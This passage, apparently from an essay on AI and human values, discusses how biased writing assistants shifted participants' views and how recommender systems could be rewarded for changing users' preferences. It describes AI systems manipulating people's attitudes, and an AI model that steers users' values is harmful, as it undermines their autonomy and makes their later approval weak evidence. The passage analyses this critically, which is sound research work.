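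Even autocomplete, the simplest amplifier, can shift people's attitudes. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants changed participants' views on social issues, even though the researchers had warned participants about the bias. When someone accepts a suggested sentence, the prediction comes true even if they would not have written that sentence themselves.

Developers could record people's values before those people use a system and judge the system by that record, which would remove the reward for changing their values. But developers would then face the problem of Gail's recommender, which served interests she no longer had. Reflection might not settle which values to use, since Gail in January and Gail in April could both reflect and still disagree. If both would welcome the change, as they might with archery, the system can safely follow it. If only the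 later Gail approves, her approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because the system helped produce that approval.
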